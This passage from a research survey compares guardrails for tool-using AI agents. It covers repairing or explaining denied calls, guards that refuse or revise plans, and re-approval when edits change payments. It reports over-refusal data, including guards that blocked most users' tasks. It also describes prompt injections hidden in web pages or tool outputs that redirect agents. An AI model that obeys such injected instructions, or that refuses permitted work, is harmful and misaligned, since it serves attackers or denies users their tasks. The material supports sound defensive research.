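| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool that it was allowed to use | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different arguments | 252 |
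| No call, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| No call, because the policy rules the action out | 153 |

Only the 252 denials in the third row, about 16 per cent of the total, could be fixed by editing the arguments. For 88 of them, the search found an edit and proved it was permitted, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. For another 47, it had no candidates to try, so the result depends partly on how complete the candidate lists were.

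The repairs were also concentrated in a few kinds of call. In 64 of them, the search redirected a refund to the order's original payment method. In another 18, it charged a card for a flight change instead of using a travel certificate. It repaired 64 of the 65 denied returns but none of the 38 denied flight bookings.

Sending a refund to the original payment method is often harmless, though not if the customer has lost access to that account. Charging a card is more serious, because the customer has to pay money that the certificate was meant to save. If the airline doesn't accept certificates for flight changes, no edit to the call can preserve that saving, but the agent could explain the rule and let the customer choose between paying by card and keeping the old flight. If the software charged the card without asking and the customer would have kept the old flight, the repair would be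 a distortion, because a permitted alternative would have served the customer better.

Another repair changed which bill a customer had to pay. The smallest model had requested payment of a telephone bill that wasn't yet overdue, and the search proved that requesting payment of the customer's overdue bill was permitted. In a different task with the same bills, an agent that received an explanation of the denial made this switch itself and succeeded. The repair changed a single argument, and it was useful only because the overdue bill was the one that mattered for the task.

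### Why the replay does not measure the effect of repairs

The agents never received these repairs, because the search ran after the conversations had ended. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later issued the repaired call on its own, and the task succeeded in 16 of those (73 per cent). In the other 66 cases, the task succeeded in 7 (11 per cent). This difference doesn't show what would have happened if the software had imposed the repairs.

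An agent that finds the permitted call itself may have understood the rule or asked the customer a useful question, and either would help it with the rest of the task. It may also have had an easier task. When software repairs the call instead, the agent gains none of that understanding. Repairing the calls could therefore rescue many of the 66 cases or hardly any.

The figures suggest that the search often finds a call that belongs to a successful solution. Measuring the effect of repairs would require an experiment in which each denied call randomly receives a repair, an explanation or a bare refusal, followed by a comparison of how many tasks succeed.

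An agent that doesn't know its call was repaired may also respond badly to the result. If it tried to pay 70 and receives a receipt for 40, it might conclude that the payment went wrong and send the missing 30, or start again with another account. This resembles the arbiter whose shield suppressed a start signal while the circuit's internal state still recorded the transfer as under way.

Agent software already lets people make such edits. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the documentation for a widely used agent framework, explains how a reviewer can change a call's arguments before it runs. It advises keeping edits small, because a large one may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach, run the tool several times or take unexpected actions. By default, the framework adds a note to the result telling the model that a reviewer replaced the call. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software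 lists three separate options: editing a call, rejecting it with a reason, and blocking it while suggesting an alternative. The application's developers decide which to use.

### Returning the reason to the agent

LeanGuard can also leave the repair to the agent. It returns the rule the call broke and a hint in plain language, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Sankar and colleagues compared this feedback with a bare denial, where the agent learns only that the call did not run. They counted an action as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action.

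| | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Actions recovered | – | 34 | 48 |

Agents recovered from 9.1 per cent of denied actions when the denial included feedback and from 5.5 per cent when it did not, a statistically significant difference. They completed significantly fewer tasks with bare denials than with no guardrail. Task completion with feedback did not differ significantly from either.

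Four of the five models completed more tasks with feedback than with bare denials. The largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9 per cent with bare denials to 71.2 per cent with feedback, but feedback can't explain most of that drop. The model solved 43 tasks only in the runs with bare denials, and for 35 of these, the corresponding run with feedback contained no denial. Each run used a simulated customer whose replies varied, so two runs could differ before the guardrail intervened.

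Most denied actions were never recovered under either method. Of the 1,613 denials, 344 concerned actions that were already done or that the policy rules out, so these should not have been recovered. But agents also ignored useful information. After 22 per cent of denials with feedback, and 30 per cent of bare denials, the agent's next attempt at the action was the same call, which LeanGuard denied again.

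*MetaPermit* (2026) also reports that feedback helped in a test of 70 attack cases known to trigger denials. When the agent learned which condition had failed, it still completed the user's task in half of the denied cases, more often than with a generic message or no message. It also ran into repeated denials less often, and no attack succeeded.

Even a clear reason for a refusal isn't always enough for a model to fix its call. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes models that put the fields of a call in the wrong places. The refusal named the missing fields, but one model sent the same faulty call four more times, and another tried four new arrangements that were also wrong. Changing what the server accepted helped more than rewording its messages. If only the layout of a call is wrong and its meaning is clear, software can correct it with little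 risk to the user's intent, but changing who receives a payment is much riskier.

### Guardrails that choose between refusing and revising

Feedback is especially useful when only part of an agent's plan is harmful. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker adds an instruction to the user's request or to text that the agent reads, such as a web page. The agent may then plan to carry out both the user's task and the attacker's. A guardrail that can only allow or block must either let the attack through or block the user's task along with it.

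*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guardrail in which a 9-billion-parameter model chooses "proceed", "refuse" or "update" before each action. If it chooses "update", it explains what is wrong, the agent writes a new plan, and the guardrail checks that plan too. The agent can revise a plan up to three times. One further revision was enough to reach a decision to proceed or refuse in 93.4 per cent of cases.

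Sun and colleagues tested the method, called TRIAD, on four agents. The table averages their results over these agents and over injections into the user's request and tool outputs. All three guards worked in the same loop and could send their objections back to the agent. TS-Guard is an older model that rates how safe each step is.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed | Refusals |
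|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| TS-Guard | 7.5% | 15.7% | 62.7% |
| TRIAD's model before training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| TRIAD's model after training | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The two guards that refused most often stopped the most attacks, but agents completed fewer of the users' tasks with them than with no guard. In the worst case, one agent with TS-Guard completed only 0.6 per cent of tasks when the attack came through a tool's output. The loop was therefore not enough without a guard that could recognise when a plan was worth revising. TRIAD's model learned to do this from examples labelled by a larger model.

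That training nearly doubled the rate of successful attacks, from 5.5 to 10.4 per cent. The trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that summarises web pages. It's harder to justify for one that can delete backups, because a single successful attack may do more harm than many refused tasks.

Verma and colleagues, whose study of rewritten replies appeared in the previous section, found smaller benefits in 6,400 tests of agents with tools. Unsafe calls occurred in 10.6 per cent of runs without a guardrail and 7.7 per cent with a check before each call. Letting the agent revise a blocked plan lowered the rate to 7.1 per cent, but this further drop was not statistically significant. Agents completed between 70 and 72 per cent of tasks in every condition, so the revisions did not measurably reduce task completion.

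A guardrail also needs a rule for when to stop asking for revisions. The guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can pass a call, block it or return a correction, such as the name of a missing argument. If the agent runs out of attempts, the guardrail blocks the call for good and sends a person an alert with the full history. This design recovered 19.9 per cent of the agents' failures and wrongly interfered in 0.5 per cent of correct runs. Over half of the stronger models' failures came from leaving out a required call. These failures leave no call to edit, so the guardrail has a separate check for skipped steps.

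Judging single actions well doesn't guarantee safer results either. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer on 45 tasks, each with a safe solution and a tempting unsafe shortcut. The best guard classified 79.9 per cent of individual actions correctly in a separate test, but in the full tasks it reduced unsafe completions only from 17 to 15 (37.8 to 33.3 per cent). Agents still completed 62.2 per cent of tasks safely, the same share as without the guard, so it prevented some harm but didn't lead them to the safe solution more often.

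### What the proof covers

A LeanGuard proof shows that the Lean policy permits the edited call in the situation where the search found the edit. If the situation changes before the call runs, the proof no longer applies, so every repaired call must pass the ordinary check again.

Sankar and colleagues note that the proofs would not reveal a mistake in translating the company's written policy into Lean. They also formalised only the rules that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model compared conversations with the written policy and flagged 6.5 per cent of those with LeanGuard and feedback, although LeanGuard had approved every call in them. Some of these judgments were wrong because the model ignored facts from the database. Others concerned real requirements that the Lean policy left out, such as a limit on how much mobile data a customer can add in total.

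The proof also depends on an accurate record of what the customer approved. Software has to produce that record from a free-form conversation, and this step is outside the verified part of the system. In one documented error, the record omitted the payment limit the customer had set. A valid proof based on that record could still allow a payment above the limit.

EditOK has a similar weakness. Lean can confirm that an edit satisfies the condition as written, but not that the condition describes what the user wants. If EditOK only requires the items and amount of a refund to stay the same, it accepts any change of destination. If it requires every detail the customer mentioned to stay the same, it rejects a change of destination whenever the customer asked for a gift card. This stricter version protects the customer's choice but would rule out many of the repairs the search found.

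### When the user has to agree again

In LeanGuard, a customer's confirmation covers one exact action, including its arguments and the details the customer saw, and the agent can use it only once. Approval of a refund to a gift card therefore doesn't authorise a refund to a credit card. *HALO* (2026) has a similar rule for agents that revise a blocked action. The revised action keeps none of the original's authority and has to pass every check from the beginning.

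Requiring a new approval for every edit would often make users repeat themselves. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks which approvals a change affects. Suppose a user is booking flights for two passengers and changes the date for one of them. The new fare is $120, but the user set a limit of $100. The software shows the new fare and the $20 excess and requests approval to raise the limit for that passenger. The other passenger's approval stays in force. These requests, which Wang and colleagues call "minimal repairs", repair only the missing permission and leave the arguments of the proposed call unchanged.

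It treats a new value in one of three ways. If the value adds no new consequence, the existing approval covers it. If the user set a limit, any value within it counts as approved. If the value creates a new consequence, the user has to approve that consequence separately. For example, paying a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate forfeits $152. A user may approve paying with the certificate without noticing the loss, so the software states the loss and asks the user to approve it.

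These rules also help with the repairs described earlier. A donor who authorised "up to 70" has already approved 40, but one who asked for exactly 70 has not. Charging a card instead of a certificate creates a new expense, so the customer has to agree to it, even if a proof shows that the airline permits the charge.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench with three models. Tasks with an unsafe change fell from 75 without the system to 8 with it. When they removed the separate approval of consequences on the airline tasks, those with an unsafe change rose from 6 to 18 across the three models. Approving the exact call was evidently not enough to make users' consent informed.

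They also built a test in which permissions or facts change after the user has approved an action, and the user answers at most four further questions. Reusing the old approval led to 702 unsafe cases. Starting again from nothing led to no unsafe cases, but completed only 25.0 per cent of cases correctly because the questions ran out. Asking only about what had changed also led to no unsafe cases, and completed 91.7 per cent correctly. The users in all these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how carefully real people would read the questions.

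Li (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, points out that users who tire of too many permission requests tend to grant a tool permanent permission. An agent given this permission to read source code can later use the same tool to read passwords. Li's system turns each of the user's decisions into a boundary, allows later calls inside it and asks again when a call would cross it. Of 16 people who tried it, 15 preferred it to the alternatives, and all 16 trusted it more than a language model that decides when to ask.

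*Concordat* (2026) is stricter. The agent has no access to tools that change a booking until the customer has said yes to the exact change it described. Some simulated customers in the test were in a hurry and at first replied with something like "just do it". The agent is instructed not to treat that as consent, so it has to restate the change in one sentence and ask again. This creates a clear record of what the customer agreed to, and the extra question seems reasonable when an edit has moved a charge to another card. For a small correction within a limit the customer has already set, it would mostly be a nuisance.

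Approving calls one at a time can also hide their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that an action can be harmless by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose a user has told an agent not to share a salary file outside the company. The agent copies the file into a project folder, then proposes to share the folder with a supplier. A filter that checks only whether this supplier can edit files might change the access from "edit" to "view" and permit the call, though the supplier could still read the salaries. The paper recommends that a request for approval restate the user's intent and show the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones. Here, the user would see that sharing the folder with either kind of access also shares the salary file.
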